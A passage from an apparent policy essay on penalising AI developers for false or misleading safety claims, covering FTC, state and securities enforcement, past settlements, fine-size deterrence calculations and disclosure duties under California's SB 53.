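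These rules suit claims about how well a product works but may be less useful for catastrophic risk, because a customer might buy the same chatbot whether or not it could help a stranger build a weapon. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Duball mentions reports that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

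State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. Florida's case against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. This is much less than California's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of 60,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $600 million.

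In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but relies on "information and belief" for everything else. An authority can quickly copy a company's assurances from its website, but it may need years to prove what the company knew when it published them.

Securities law matters more now that AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed for a public listing in June 2026, and days later the attorney general of New York served it with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Anthropic also filed, and declared in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

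Investors who buy shares in such an offering can sue under Section 11, the same rule as in *Omnicare*, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements elsewhere, such as in a system card, investors generally must show, under a different rule, that the company lied or was reckless. Damages can be far larger than a regulator's fine. If a company sold $50 billion of shares and the price fell 4 percent when the truth came out, buyers could claim as much as $2 billion. The company would owe less if it could show that the price fell for other reasons.

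Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a company hides a danger that would mostly hurt people other than its investors, its share price may hardly change when the danger is discovered. A false claim about safety matters more to investors when the truth would delay a release, bring lawsuits or drive away customers.

### What authorities have punished so far

American authorities have acted against several companies for false claims about AI, but none of the cases below concerned a frontier developer or a catastrophic risk.

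| Case | What the company claimed | What the authority alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not used the data that way | $225,000 penalty |
| SEC and Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Its medical summaries had fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | No fine; five years of conditions |
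| FTC and Workado, 2025 | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | A test found 53 percent on general text | No fine; an order to have evidence for future claims |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had the simplest questions to answer. An examiner could look at Delphia's systems to find out whether it used its clients' data to make predictions. The company admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not, but kept making similar claims in its marketing.

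The FTC could test Workado's product itself or rely on someone else's test, because the company had published a number. Workado had trained its detector mainly on academic writing, which helps to explain why it did little better than chance on other texts. A company can mislead customers about where an accurate test result applies. An AI developer could do the same by testing its safeguards only in English and describing them as effective everywhere.

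Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. To support its claimed severe error rate of less than 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Its settlement with Texas, in which it denied wrongdoing, requires it to explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor confirm its claims. For a misleading statistic, this requirement may be more useful than a small fine because it gives future customers information they can use.

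All four companies settled, so none of the cases tested in court how the law applies to an opinion about AI risk. The fines total $400,000, which may have been enough to embarrass two small investment firms but gives a company with billions in revenue little reason to worry. The cases show that authorities can win when a company makes a specific claim. If Delphia had written only that it believed AI could improve investing, the SEC would have had no specific claim to disprove.

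### How large a fine has to be

The current limits on fines are far too low to deter a large company. Suppose a developer can gain $50 million by publishing a false safety claim and releasing its model early, and has a 30 percent chance of being held liable. If it cares only about money, the fine has to exceed $50 million divided by 0.3, or about $167 million, to deter it.

| Fine | Expected cost at a 30 percent chance | Expected result of the false claim |
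|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the limit in SB 53 | $0.3 million | Gain of $49.7 million |
| $10 million, the limit before lawmakers cut it | $3 million | Gain of $47 million |
| $167 million | $50 million | Roughly zero |
| $600 million, or 3 percent of $20 billion in turnover | $180 million | Loss of $130 million |

With a limit of $1 million, the false claim would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught, so better detection would not deter it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. To reach $167 million, California would have to prove 167 separate violations and obtain the maximum for each one.

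If the fine were $600 million, any chance of liability above 8.3 percent would make the false claim unprofitable. But that is the maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, and the Commission has to consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted. If it imposed a quarter of the maximum, or $150 million, a 30 percent chance of liability would bring the expected cost to $45 million, and the company would still come out $5 million ahead. Companies will therefore watch the first few fines closely to see how near they come to the maximum.

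The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) takes a different view of SB 53, calling $1 million a "high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply and keep records. That is plausible for simple duties. A developer might save $200,000 by not writing a required report, but anyone can see that the report is missing, so a likely $1 million fine would be a good reason to write it. The argument is less plausible for false claims, which can bring in much more money and are much harder to detect.

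Companies can lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, staff may resign, and a finding by the attorney general could help investors win their own cases. If these losses totaled $200 million, a developer with a 30 percent chance of liability would expect to lose $60 million, which is more than it gained. The small fine might then matter mainly because a public finding comes with it. But a company may give little weight to its future reputation if it expects a favorable headline now and a court case in four years.

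Legislators could raise the limit to a percentage of revenue, as the EU has done, or let courts take away whatever the company earned from the false claim. Taking away the gain would not be enough by itself, because a company that makes $50 million from a false claim and gives it back only if caught still profits on average.

### Would companies just say less?

Penalties for false statements can encourage even honest companies to say less. Suppose a careful developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a court will wrongly find a particular statement misleading. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine for publishing the statement is at most $20,000. If the maximum is $600 million, the expected fine could be as high as $12 million. The developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to replace a detailed account of its tests with a sentence about how seriously it takes safety,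 which no one could prove false or learn anything from.

This would be a considerable loss, because companies volunteered many of the details that make their reports worth checking. Critics of SB 53 also worry that staff will avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews, especially when their views are unpopular.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Omnicare. It pointed out that sellers have a strong reason to keep talking about their products because they want to sell them. It saw no sign that liability for misleading statements of fact had made companies hide useful information. A company worried about an opinion can explain the basis for it or make clear how tentative it is. The Court said that if the rule discouraged misleading opinions, that was "all to the good".

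Those arguments are weaker for AI safety. Investors may refuse to buy shares from a company that tells them nothing, and securities law requires a long list of disclosures anyway. Buyers of AI models mostly want to know whether the product is useful, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophe may not be customers. Without a legal duty to disclose, a developer can leave out its estimate of catastrophic risk and lose few sales.

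A penalty for false statements therefore has to come with a duty to disclose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the expert group whose report led to SB 53 compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. A ban on lying alone would have let those companies withhold their research, as long as they said nothing about health. Ziosi and co-authors describe SB 53 as an attempt to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy. A law that made companies afraid to disclose anything would reduce that evidence. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

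When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But a company can write a summary that reveals very little. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have required developers to disclose how much time and access they gave outside evaluators, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their freedom to report. Lawmakers removed these requirements, though readers would need that information to judge whether a favorable review means much.

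A stronger duty would have to focus on facts. American courts are wary of laws that force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A rule that made AI companies rate their own danger might face the same objection. A rule that made them list their tests and results should be easier to defend in court, and a list is also harder to fudge than a rating.

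Such a list could include unfinished tests, with the number of attempts, the amount of text the model could process and the reason for stopping. Companies could redact dangerous details under SB 53's existing rules. As with incident reports, the law could also be more lenient with companies that correct a mistake promptly and before an investigation begins.

Under this rule, the company that makes Model K would have had to publish 4 out of 12 next to 2 out of 40. It could still have said it believed the risk was very low, and readers could have decided whether they agreed. If it had left the longer test off the list, the attorney general could have shown that the list was false from the test logs alone, without arguing about what "very low" implies.
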